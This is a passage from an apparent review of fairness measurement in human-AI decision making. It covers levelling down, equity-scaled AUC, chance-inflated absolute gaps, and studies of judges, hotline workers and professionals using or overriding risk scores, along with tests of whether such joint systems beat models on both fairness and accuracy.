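Many methods for making models fairer do this automatically. A rule that two groups must have equal rates doesn't specify what that rate should be, so developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. Changing a borderline decision reduces accuracy only slightly, because the model was nearly as likely to be wrong as right. The most accurate way to equalise the rates is therefore to change borderline decisions in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's.

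Losses for the better-off group can be justified if they make gains possible for others. A clinic that can do at most 100 scans a week may have to offer fewer to group A in order to offer more to group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody.

Such losses do happen. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several fairness methods on US census survey data. One method, which equalised error rates by giving each group its own threshold, lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found a similar problem in practice. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it chose who saw certain ads, including ads for housing and jobs. The differences measured under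 the settlement shrank, but the ads became more expensive to show, so fewer people saw them.

The simplest protection is to report each group's rates beside the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues also propose a minimum acceptable rate for every group, which developers can meet only by improving results for the groups below it. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) and *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) count a smaller gap as progress only if performance is also maintained.

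### Equity-scaled scores

Some researchers instead combine accuracy and fairness into one number. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, proposed the equity-scaled AUC because a model that is equally bad for everyone has no gap. It takes the AUC for all patients and reduces it according to how far each group's AUC is from that figure:

ES-AUC = AUC / (1 + Σ |AUC − AUC of each group|)

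The same formula works for accuracy. The model alone in the table is right 85% of the time overall, and each group's accuracy differs from that by five points, so its equity-scaled accuracy is 0.85/1.10 = 77.3%. The reviewers who correct errors about group B rightly raise the score to 84.6%. But the reviewers who add errors about group A also raise it, to 79.4%, and even those who add errors about both groups raise it to 78.7%. With two groups of equal size, a small loss of accuracy for the better-off group increases the score whenever the score is above 50%. The formula was supposed to prevent trading accuracy for equality, but it only limits how much accuracy can be lost for a given reduction in the gap.

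A method with a good score can also make final decisions that differ widely between groups. In Luo and colleagues' own tests on eye scans, the method with the best equity-scaled AUC by race (81.0%) had the widest gaps in its yes-or-no decisions. The share of patients it flagged differed by 17.3 points between racial groups, and the larger of its two error-rate gaps was 15.2 points.

One reason is that AUC mixes the two kinds of error. For yes-or-no decisions, it is the average of the share of sick patients caught and the share of healthy patients cleared. Suppose doctors catch 90% of cancers and clear 70% of healthy patients in group A, but catch 70% and clear 90% in group B. The AUC is 80% for both groups, so there is no penalty, even though doctors miss 30% of the cancers in group B and only 10% in group A.

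AUC within each group also doesn't measure how the model ranks people in one group against people in another, which matters if everyone faces the same threshold. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* describes a model with almost the same AUC for Hispanic or Latino people (0.781) as for others (0.777). When the comparison also included pairs with one person from each group, the figures were 0.710 and 0.785.

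The equity-scaled score can rise even when the gap does not shrink. Suppose that, compared with the model alone in the table, reviewers raised accuracy by five points for both groups, to 95% and 85%. The equity-scaled accuracy would rise from 77.3% to 81.8%, but the gap would still be 10 points.

Researchers do not agree on the formula for equity-scaled AUC. *FairEnc* (2026) uses the original, while *FairMedFM* (2024) replaces the sum with the standard deviation across groups, which would give the model alone in the table 81.0% instead of 77.3%. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) prints a minus sign in place of the plus, surely by mistake, since a wider gap would then raise the score. In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) reviewed 62 measures and rated equity-scaled AUC "inadvisable to use". They prefer to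 ask whether a model performs acceptably for every group. They also found that most fairness measures come without confidence intervals, a serious omission when groups are small.

### Gaps from chance alone

Suppose two people each judge four white and four Black parole candidates, and both have a 60% chance of being right about any candidate, whatever the candidate's race. By luck, one might be right about three white and two Black candidates, and the other about two white and three Black candidates. Their accuracy gaps are +25 and −25 points, which average to zero. If a researcher averages the absolute gaps instead, these chance differences can't cancel, so the average is 25 points and two unbiased people appear badly biased.

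Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that all the common summaries of group differences they examined are too high on average for this reason. In their simulations, the exaggeration grew as they split 5,000 people into more and smaller groups. Repeatedly resampling the data, the usual way to get a confidence interval, made the exaggeration worse because resampling adds more noise. When every group had the same true accuracy, none of the standard 95% intervals from 1,000 runs included the correct value.

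Other fairness statistics need a chance baseline too. Tomar counted how often a method that had narrowed a gap by race or by sex had also made things worse for a group defined by both, such as Black women. This happened in 69.9% of cases, but retraining an ordinary model with a different random seed and no fairness method gave a rate of 55.0%.

### The parole study

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments to measure how fair people's decisions are when they work with an AI. Most earlier studies on explaining an AI's biases measured only whether people thought the AI was fair.

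The researchers recruited 48 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. None were parole experts. Participants granted or denied parole to candidates whose criminal histories came from the Broward County data. The researchers had paired each history with both races and both sexes, so neither race nor sex could help predict who had reoffended.

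Every participant made decisions under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing the AI's racial bias. The researchers used 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third to cover every combination of race, sex, outcome, advice and high or low bias. Half of the candidates in each condition were Black and half were white.

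For each participant, the researchers took the absolute difference between accuracy for Black and for white candidates, then averaged these gaps:

| | Decisions per racial group | Accuracy | Average gap by race | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4 | 60.2% | 26.6 points | 26.7 points |
| With AI advice | 8 | 59.4% | 16.7 points | 19.2 points |
| With AI advice and bias chart | 16 | 59.8% | 11.1 points | 13.7 points |

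Daish and colleagues interpret the fall from 26.6 to 11.1 points as a gain in fairness. The last column, calculated separately from their paper, shows the average gap that chance alone would produce for an unbiased person with a 60% chance of being right about each candidate. This gap falls by half simply because people make more decisions, and the participants' gaps never exceeded it.

This simplified calculation treats all participants as equally skilled, all candidates as equally hard to judge and all decisions as independent. In practice, participants' habits can make the chance gap smaller. For example, a participant who always followed the AI would be right about exactly half of each group and have no gap. Such habits may explain why the gaps with AI advice are slightly below the calculated ones.

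The results by sex support the same conclusion. The gap between male and female candidates fell from 24.5 to 17.2 to 11.0 points, although the chart was only about race. Daish and colleagues report that these falls are statistically significant, but chance gaps could still be the cause. With 48 unbiased participants, the expected drop from 26.7 to 13.7 points would be more than three times its standard error, so a significance test would usually detect it.

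The researchers considered this problem. They say they ran a simulation before the study and found that the extra variability from asking 8, 16 and 32 questions was "non-significant". This appears to conflict with the calculation above, perhaps because the simulation tested a measure that extra questions do not shift, such as accuracy itself.

They also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45.3% to 53.5% to 62.8%. The increase may be partly another effect of small numbers. Half of the candidates reoffended, so if participants were right 60% of the time, their correct denials must have outnumbered their wrong ones. The 45.3% average is probably that low because some participants denied parole to very few of their eight candidates, or to none.

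The absolute gap is a poor detector of bias when each person makes few decisions, so none of this shows that the charts failed to help. If every participant had been 65% accurate for white candidates and 55% accurate for Black candidates, the expected absolute gap with four decisions per group would have been 27.8 points, barely more than the 26.7 points expected with no bias.

The study also has no meaningful model-alone baseline. The researchers balanced the AI's advice against the truth, so it was right about exactly half of the candidates in every group. Used alone, this AI would show no fairness gap but would be no better than chance. The researchers also made up the charts, using a random number generator to produce the bias. This design is a reasonable way to isolate how people react to such charts, but it cannot show whether people and a useful model together are fairer than the model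 alone.

### Better measurements

The easiest improvement is to give every condition the same number of decisions per group. Researchers who already have unequal numbers can draw four decisions per racial group at random from each condition, calculate the gap, and repeat this many times. This makes the conditions comparable, although chance would still account for most of each gap.

Keeping the sign of each person's accuracy gap solves that problem. If researchers subtract each person's accuracy for Black candidates from their accuracy for white candidates and average the differences, chance variation cancels out. In the parole study, this average would have a standard error of about 5 points with four decisions per group and 2.5 points with sixteen. A shared bias of 10 points would be detectable, at least in the longer conditions.

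Daish and colleagues dropped the signs because their pilot studies suggested that opposite biases were cancelling out. This is a fair concern, because a Black candidate who faces a hostile judge gains nothing from another judge's hostility to white candidates. But researchers can measure how bias differs between people without mistaking chance for bias.

One way is to average the squared gaps and subtract the part due to chance, as Lum and colleagues do for differences between groups. The published averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough version. With accuracy expressed as a fraction, the participants' average squared gap by race was about 0.12 when they decided alone, 0.043 with advice and 0.022 with the chart. Chance alone would give 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03, so bias isn't needed to explain the gaps. But the estimate for unaided decisions is imprecise, and individual participants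 could still have had biases of around 20 percentage points in either direction when deciding alone.

A multilevel model does the same job with the individual decisions. In a simple version,

log-odds that person *i* is right = aᵢ + (b + bᵢ) × group

where *group* is 1 for white candidates and 0 for Black candidates. Here aᵢ reflects the person's skill, *b* is the bias that everyone shares, and bᵢ is how far this person departs from it. Opposite biases cancel in *b* but show up as a wide spread in bᵢ, which the model estimates separately from luck. Researchers can add a term for how hard each candidate is to judge, and let *b* and the spread differ between conditions.

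Permutation tests require fewer assumptions about the data. To test the parole results, a researcher would shuffle the race labels among each participant's candidates, keeping reoffenders and non-reoffenders separate, and recalculate the average gap. Thousands of shuffles would show what gaps to expect in that condition if race made no difference. Because the decisions stay the same, the shuffles also account for participants' habits, such as granting parole to nearly everyone.

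DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) that a simple shuffle tests whether the two groups are alike in every way. In ordinary records, groups often differ in size and in how much their cases vary, so the test can show a gap even when the rates of interest are equal. They recommend dividing the gap by its standard error before comparing it with the shuffled versions. The parole study is less prone to this problem because its groups were the same size and had matching criminal histories.

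Researchers should also choose the measure, the groups and the smallest gap that matters before they see any results. Daish and colleagues switched to absolute gaps after their pilots, then tested five kinds of gap for each of race and sex. They adjusted for the number of tests, which guards against a chance result on one of them but does not help when asking more questions shrinks all ten gaps at once.

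## Evidence on fairness when people use or override scores

Developers often try to make a model fairer by leaving out each person's race or gender. If the model decides alone, two people who differ only in race or gender get the same result. But if a person makes the decision and can see the information left out of the model, omitting it can make the decisions less fair. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess showed why with a mathematical model, and then ran an online experiment.

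### How a blind score can preserve bias

Suppose an evaluator must predict applicants' test scores. Group A averages 60 and group B averages 58, but the evaluator believes the averages are 64 and 54. A model has the results of 32 past applicants, 16 from each group. If the model ignores the groups, it predicts about 59 for everyone. The evaluator can learn the overall average from this prediction but nothing about the difference between the groups, and so still predicts about 64 for group A and 54 for group B.

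If the model instead gives a separate average for each group, the evaluator sees about 60 and 58 and has a reason to reconsider. A rational evaluator's predictions will then have an average gap of

wΔ + (1 − w)δ

Here Δ is the true gap, δ is the gap the evaluator expected, and *w* = mτ²/(σ² + mτ²) is the weight the evaluator gives to the data. In this formula, *m* is the number of past applicants in each group, σ is how much individuals within a group vary, and τ is how unsure the evaluator was about each group's average. If σ is 10 points and τ is 5, *w* is 0.8, and the expected gap falls from 10 points to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6.

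The last column gives each arrangement's average squared error under the same assumptions, excluding unpredictable variation between individuals.

| | Average gap | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 10 | 16.0 |
| Blind model alone | 0 | 4.1 |
| Group-specific model alone | 2 | 6.3 |
| Evaluator with blind model | 10 | 18.0 |
| Evaluator with group-specific model | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The blind model has the smallest gap and the smallest error when it decides alone. Give it to this evaluator, and the gap is as wide as it was without any model. The error even grows slightly, because the evaluator already had the overall average right and the 32 past results add some noise to it. The group-specific model looks worse alone but helps the evaluator far more. (With so few past cases, the blind model is also the more accurate of the two models alone. The group-specific one would overtake it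 if the true gap were more than about 3.5 points.)

This reversal happens only if the evaluator overestimates the gap and is willing to learn. An evaluator who believed the groups were equal would produce no gap with the blind model and a gap of 1.6 points with the group-specific one. Better information would not help if the evaluator simply disliked group B. If the past results were biased, the separate averages would pass that bias on.

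In one experiment, 1,241 people made 14,248 guesses about how well others had done in a short maths test. They saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of earlier test-takers. Some participants saw averages that combined men and women, and others saw the average for the test-taker's own gender. Women had done better than men on the test. Participants who saw combined averages still rated women lower than men, but those who saw separate averages showed no such difference.

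That result seems to come from the mathematical model, but a second comparison complicates this explanation. When men and women had the same mix of ages and education, participants with combined averages rated them about equally, while those with separate averages favoured women. So participants do not seem to have marked women down because of their gender. Women in the data were less likely to have a four-year degree, and participants apparently misjudged how education related to scores for each gender. These preliminary results compare the gender gap in participants' guesses with the gap in the averages themselves. The averages can stand in for a model alone when measuring fairness, but not when measuring accuracy.

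### Unequal responses to the same score

People can also add a gap by trusting a model more for one group than for another. Green and Chen tested this in *Disparate Interactions* (2019) with 554 laypeople and a five-feature bail model like the one in their later experiment. Participants estimated how likely each of 25 released defendants was to miss court or be rearrested, and a random subset of them saw the model's prediction. The score in the table is one minus the squared error, so higher is better.

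| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the model | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

To see how the model changed people's minds, Green and Chen calculated its influence on the predictions about each defendant:

influence = (t − c)/(r − c)

Here *c* is the average prediction by people without the model, *t* is the average by people with it, and *r* is the model's prediction. If the average prediction of a defendant's risk is 30% without the model and 44% with it, and the model predicts 50%, the influence is 14/20, or 0.7.

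When the model's prediction was lower than people's, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants, about a quarter more than the 0.54 for white defendants, but the effect on predicted risk was small. In these cases the model raised predictions by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and this difference could be due to chance. A second analysis, which treated every prediction separately, found a significant difference, but predictions about the same defendant are not independent.

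Participants' estimates also averaged 2.4 points above the model's prediction for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants. After Green and Chen controlled for the defendants' records and other characteristics, race was not significantly associated with these departures from the model. Participants seem to have raised their estimates for people with long criminal records, which the model had already taken into account. Black defendants had longer records on average, so this double counting affected them more.

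With the model's help, participants wrongly rated 18.3% of Black defendants and 9.0% of white defendants as likely to violate their release. That gap is large, but in both groups the model's help moved participants' false positive rate about 39% of the way from their unaided rate to the model's. The gap with the model's help therefore fell between the gap for people alone and the gap for the model alone. Even when people respond unevenly to advice, their error-rate gap can shrink if the model's own gap is smaller than theirs.

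Green and Chen then tested whether presenting the model's advice differently would help. In the bail half of their second experiment, 1,156 people each judged 40 defendants, either without the model's advice or with one of five versions of it. The table shows three versions that illustrate the range of results. Its last two columns give the differences between Black and white defendants in how much the model influenced participants when it predicted a higher risk, and in how far participants departed from its prediction.

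| | Average score | Difference in influence | Difference in departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | n/a | n/a |
| Prediction shown | 0.774 | 0.38 | 2.3 points |
| Person guesses first, then sees prediction | 0.782 | 0.07 | 0.6 points |
| Prediction shown, then the true outcome | 0.751 | 0.38 | 4.1 points |
| Model alone | 0.803 | n/a | 0 |

Guessing first was the best of the five versions for both accuracy and even-handedness. Part of the fall in the influence column may come from how influence was calculated. For people who guessed first, the starting point for the calculation was their own first guess, so any racial bias in that guess dropped out. For everyone else, the starting point was the average guess of people who worked alone. The departures column does not have this problem and also shows a large improvement.

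Showing people the true outcome after each case worked surprisingly badly, so it would be a poor way to train judges to use a score. A defendant either violates release or doesn't, and many participants responded by moving their next predictions towards 0% or 100%.

However, departures from the model's scores are a limited measure of fairness. The model alone has none by definition, whatever errors it makes, so a person who corrected a biased model would appear biased.

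### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Judges have more at stake than online participants, because they may have to answer for releasing someone who commits a crime. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail for defendants scored as low or moderate risk. Judges already received the risk levels, so only the recommendation was new. They could override it by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk".

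Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed 142,089 bail decisions from before and after the change, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison group. The recommendation made judges more lenient to both races, but not equally. It raised the share of defendants who got lenient bail, meaning no money required, by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. (If some judges had ignored the risk levels before the change, these figures also include the effect of starting to use them.)

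Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average. If bail decisions had followed the recommendation alone, they would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

The recommendation's effect differed by race mostly because judges who saw more Black defendants followed it less for everyone, rather than because individual judges treated Black and white defendants with the same score differently. When Albright allowed for differences between judges, the racial difference in the effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

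Suppose one judge sees 950 white and 50 Black defendants and follows a lenient recommendation 60% of the time. Another sees 500 of each and follows it 40% of the time. Neither treats the two races differently, but 53% of white defendants and 42% of Black defendants get lenient bail. To close this gap, the state would have to make the two judges follow the recommendation equally often. Training each judge to be even-handed would not help, because both already are.

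The comparison also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. The recommendation would have given lenient bail to about 90% of defendants, which limits how large the difference between groups could be. With a 3.3-point gap, about 12.8% of Black defendants and 9.5% of white defendants would have faced harsh bail, a ratio of 1.35. If judges gave lenient bail to about 45% of defendants, the 9.3-point gap would mean harsh bail for about 63% and 54%, a ratio of 1.17. The judges would then be less fair than the recommendation by the difference but fairer by the ratio. Neither measure shows whether the decisions were right.

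In 2002, Virginia courts began sentencing people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences with the help of a risk score, which recommended keeping the lowest-risk offenders out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared sentences before and after the change with sentences for offenders the score did not cover. Judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that received one.

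Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities, much as the Dane County trial did, although they could not rule out a 12% rise in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. In the half of courts that seemed to respond most to the score, Black defendants' sentences became about 17% longer relative to white defendants'. One reason is that white defendants had lower scores. Another is that judges were about three percentage points more likely to be lenient toward a white defendant than toward a Black defendant with the same high score and recommended sentence.

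Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. The racial gap in incarceration would have grown by 3.7 percentage points, but this result weakened when they assumed that some low-risk offenders would get short jail terms instead of no jail. The result for age was much firmer. The score added 13 points for being under 30, compared with 9 for having been incarcerated at least five times, and always following it would have raised the incarceration rate of people under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older people. The actual rise was 4 percentage points, because judges often overrode the score to spare young people.

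*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) reports that strictly following the risk score would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Judges who overrode the score to give young defendants shorter sentences probably did so deliberately, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A study that scored judges only on predicting crime would count many of these overrides as mistakes. The paper's simulations cover sentences but not any later crimes, so they provide a model-alone baseline for disparity but not for public safety.

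### Child-welfare workers

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score based on government records. An analysis of four years of these decisions, published by Cheng and colleagues in 2022, found that workers narrowed a racial gap when they overrode the score. The score alone would have produced a disparity of 20% between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, compared with 9% when workers decided.

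In interviews, the workers described looking at the whole situation and allowing for the score's limitations. The effect on accuracy was less clear and depended on how Cheng and colleagues measured it. The disparity from using the score alone also depends on the cutoff for investigation. Narrowing the gap would not be an improvement if the workers did it by screening out children in danger.

Evidence from a technical fault in the same county helps ease that worry. The fault caused the system to show some wrong scores, and researchers could later work out what the scores should have been. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Hotline workers hear the caller's account and can look at the family's history, so they had a fair chance of noticing a score that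 made no sense. This is good evidence that people can catch a faulty input, but weaker evidence that they can spot a bad prediction from correct inputs, which is the more common problem.

In 2022, Grimon and Mills reported a randomised trial of a risk score in child protection. Workers who had the score paid more attention to information the score left out, and fewer children later went to hospital. One would hope for this division of work between people and a model. But the trial had no group of families for whom the score alone decided, so it does not show that the workers improved on the score.

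### Overseeing a biased recommender

The child-welfare workers received scores that were wrong by accident. In two experiments on hiring and lending, people instead received advice that favoured one group.

In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 kinds of job. A simulated AI recommended candidates, with racial preferences that imitated those of real language models. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of each race at about the same rate. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. The study had no model-alone arm, but the AI's preferences were known because the researchers had set them. The study offers little evidence on accuracy because the candidates were equally qualified.

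For the larger European experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who did well.

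In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to work alone, 474 to get advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to get advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed its advice as readily as the second group followed the fair AI's.

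Working alone, the professionals favoured women, although 51% of them had said they preferred male applicants. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their bias by nationality did not fall. With the generic AI, they discriminated against both women and Italians. The fair AI's result for nationality fits the mathematical model of Gillis and colleagues, since the professionals could still see each applicant's nationality and the AI gave them no information about whether it mattered. The result for gender does not fit, because the blind advice did shift the decisions.

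Gaudeul and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. People who said they preferred a certain type of applicant did choose that type more often, but this link was no stronger or weaker with either AI than with none. The AI's recommendations influenced choices in addition to the professionals' own preferences.

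Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more with an AI than without one, and most would have earned significantly more by always following it. This was also true of the fair AI, which ignored gender and nationality, so it apparently would have chosen better than professionals who could see them. However, the comparison favors the models, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people who served as the applicants and did not keep a separate test set.

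The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards about their own work tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A bank that wants its loan officers to catch discrimination would probably have to tell them to do so and explain what to look for.

### Why the results differ

| Setting | Who decided | What the study compared | Result | Model alone? |
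|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths scores | 1,241 online participants | Gender-blind and gender-specific averages | Women rated lower with blind averages | Gap only |
| Bail, first experiment | 554 laypeople | With and without a score | Uneven response by race | Yes |
| Bail, second experiment | 1,156 laypeople | No score and five versions of advice | Uneven response in every version | Yes |
| Kentucky bail | Judges, 142,089 cases | Before and after a recommendation | Racial gap widened | Gap only |
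| Virginia sentencing | Judges, statewide records | Before and after a score | No clear change by race; young people worse off, but less than under the score alone | Simulated sentences |
| Allegheny County disparities | Hotline workers, four years of reports | Workers and the score alone | Racial gap narrower than the score's | Yes |
| Allegheny County errors | Hotline workers | Correct and faulty scores | Workers followed faulty scores less | No |
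| Child-protection trial | Child-protection workers | With and without a score | Fewer children in hospital | No |
| Résumé screening | 528 participants | No AI, neutral AI and biased AI | People copied the bias | No |
| European hiring and lending | 1,411 professionals | No AI, fair AI and generic AI | People copied much of the bias | Earnings only |

Much of the disagreement stems from differences in what people knew that the model did not. Hotline workers had information from the call itself, while Green and Chen's participants had only the model's five facts plus the defendant's race and gender. When participants overrode the model, they could only reweigh facts it had already used or react to race and gender, so they had little chance to improve on it. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people respond unevenly to a score, but it doesn't reliably show what a judge with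 a full case file would do.

Who does the overriding also matters. In Kentucky, the racial gap grew mainly because judges in different places used the recommendation differently. Shared rules and supervisors in a single hotline office leave less room for such differences. Angelova and colleagues found that judges can vary a great deal even within one city, so an average over many judges is weak evidence of what would happen if a court let only the best of them override.

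The studies also measure different disparities. Green and Chen looked at shifts in predicted risk, Albright at lenient bail decisions, and Cheng and colleagues at investigations. Virginia's judges reduced the age disparity that the score would have created, but some of them added a racial disparity. Few of these studies measured how often each group received a wrong decision. The parole study by Daish and colleagues compared accuracy by race and found gaps no larger than chance would produce.

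The choice of baseline can change the direction of the result. When judges in Virginia had the score, young defendants did 4 points worse than they had under judges without it, but 11 points better than they would have done under the score alone. One could describe the same figures as a score harming young people or as judges protecting them. In Kentucky, the racial gap in lenient bail was wider with judges and the recommendation together than under either baseline, at least when measured by the difference in rates. It was 9.3 points, compared with about 1.4 points before the recommendation, and would have been 3.3 points under the recommendation alone. For Allegheny County, the 20% and 9% figures compare the workers only with the score, so they don't show whether the workers would have had a smaller gap without it.

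## What would show a fairness gain without a loss of accuracy

Allegheny County's hotline workers narrowed the racial gap that their risk score would have produced. It is unclear whether they also made decisions less accurate, or whether a better score could have narrowed the gap without them. An agency that says its staff make a model's decisions fairer at no cost in accuracy should have to pass three tests:

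- The accuracy test: the joint system is less accurate than the model alone by no more than a margin fixed in advance.
- The gap test: the joint system has a smaller error-rate gap between groups than the model alone.
- The better-model test: the joint system has a smaller gap than a fairness-constrained model that is at least as accurate as the joint system.

Drug researchers call the first of these a non-inferiority test. It requires more than "no significant difference", which any small study can produce. Suppose a joint system and a model are right equally often in 200 cases, and exactly one of them is right in 15% of the cases. The 95% confidence interval for the joint system's accuracy minus the model's then runs from about −5.4 to +5.4 points, so the joint system could be five points worse. To pass with a margin of 2 points, the whole interval must lie above −2.

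Staff who approve every recommendation make the same decisions as the model alone, so they would pass the accuracy test but fail the gap test.

The better-model test separates what people contribute from what developers could have achieved without them. Ignoring chance, the hypothetical judges in the earlier COMPAS example would pass the accuracy test with a 2-point margin, and they would also pass the gap test. They would fail the better-model test because the equalized odds model was more accurate and had a smaller gap. The test considers only models at least as accurate as the joint system. Otherwise, a model that flags nobody could make the joint system fail, since such a model has no gap. If no available model is that accurate, the joint system passes automatically.

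Overall accuracy can hide levelling down. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70% of each would not reoffend. Reviewers wrongly flag an extra 3% of those people in the better-off group and change nothing else. The false-positive gap falls by 3 points, while overall accuracy falls by only 1.05 points, which is within a 2-point margin. The reviewers therefore pass the accuracy and gap tests without helping anyone. The better-model test might detect this, since a model can add errors just as easily. Applying the margin to each group separately is safer, because the better-off group has lost 2.1 points of accuracy and would fail.

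### The accuracy-fairness frontier

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) describes the best that models alone can do with a given set of inputs. It plots each possible algorithm by its error rates for two groups. One algorithm dominates another if it has lower error rates for both groups and a smaller difference between the two rates. The frontier consists of the algorithms that no other algorithm dominates.

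The frontier's shape depends on the inputs. With some inputs, each group has a lower error rate than the other under the algorithm that is most accurate for it. A designer can then equalize the rates by shifting errors from one group to the other, and never has a reason to raise both rates.

In other cases, one group does worse even under the algorithm that is most accurate for it, perhaps because hospitals record poorer patients' data less accurately. Suppose that algorithm is wrong about 20% of poorer patients and 8% of richer ones. No algorithm with the same inputs can get the error rate for poorer patients below 20%, so the gap can shrink only if the rate for richer patients rises. If the algorithm does not know who is poor, this will generally mean more errors for poorer patients too. *Algorithm Design* (2026), the published version of the paper, calls such inputs "group skewed" and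 concludes that only they can justify making both groups worse off for the sake of fairness. "Justify" here means only that someone who cares enough about equality could choose this. Critics of levelling down would still object.

A person may be able to get past the 20% limit. A nurse who interviews poorer patients might learn what their records leave out, and so make fewer errors about them than any algorithm that has only the records. In theory, a joint system can be beyond the frontier only if the person uses information that the model lacks. That information might just be the patient's group, if the model is not allowed to use it. Real models fall short of the frontier, however, so beating one does not prove that the person knew anything extra. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show how to use a sample to estimate the frontier and a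 given algorithm's distance from the fairest point on it.

### Testing whether a model could do better

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, devised a test of whether another algorithm could be both fairer than the current one and more accurate for each group. It has four steps:

1. Split the records at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to train a rival algorithm, by any method.
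3. On the other half, test whether the rival is more accurate for the first group, more accurate for the second, and has a smaller gap. Keep the largest of the three p-values.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value. To claim an improvement at the 5% level, the median must be below 2.5%.

One split is enough for a valid test, but an analyst who wanted to find a better algorithm could keep re-splitting the data until one split showed it. The median result across many splits is harder to manipulate.

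Auerbach and colleagues tried the test on an algorithm that a US hospital used to choose 3% of its patients for extra care. Using records for 48,784 patients, they measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the chosen patients had in the following year. In the first of seven splits of the data, the Black patients chosen by the hospital's algorithm had an average of 6.33 illnesses and the white patients 5.14. An alternative algorithm trained to predict illness chose sicker patients in both groups, with averages of 7.44 for Black patients and 7.35 for white patients. The median p-value across the splits was 0.0001. The data supported reducing the gap between the groups by up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group.

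When they instead measured accuracy by the cost of the chosen patients' care, they could no longer show that an improvement was possible. A hospital that could choose its own measure of accuracy could therefore choose whether its algorithm appeared to have room for improvement.

An agency could run this test with its joint system in place of the hospital's algorithm, because the calculation uses only decisions and outcomes. It would also have to account for the same person deciding many cases. If the test shows that the rival algorithm is better, the joint system fails the better-model test. Otherwise the result is ambiguous, as Auerbach and colleagues acknowledge, because there may be too little data or the search may have missed a better algorithm.

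An agency bears the burden of proof in the better-model test. It could train the best constrained models it can on old cases, pick the strongest, and show on new cases that the joint system has a smaller gap. An agency that wants the comparison to favor its staff has little reason to train a strong competing model, so it should let outsiders submit models too.

Missing outcomes make it harder to show a fairness gain without a loss of accuracy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) offers a partial solution. It measures fairness by the share of each group that the algorithm flags, which is known even when outcomes are not. Its method checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the fairness-accuracy frontier. If none would, the method constructs a single alternative that is more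 accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

That guarantee is strong, but it does not cover gaps in error rates. For other measures, Liu and colleagues assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, those with missing outcomes are no different from the rest. The assumption fails if a judge detains someone because of a threat that appears only in the police report.

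### Why passing every test needs no correction

Researchers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter, because every test is another chance of a false success. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the example of ten independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring a drug. The chance that at least one does so is about 22%.

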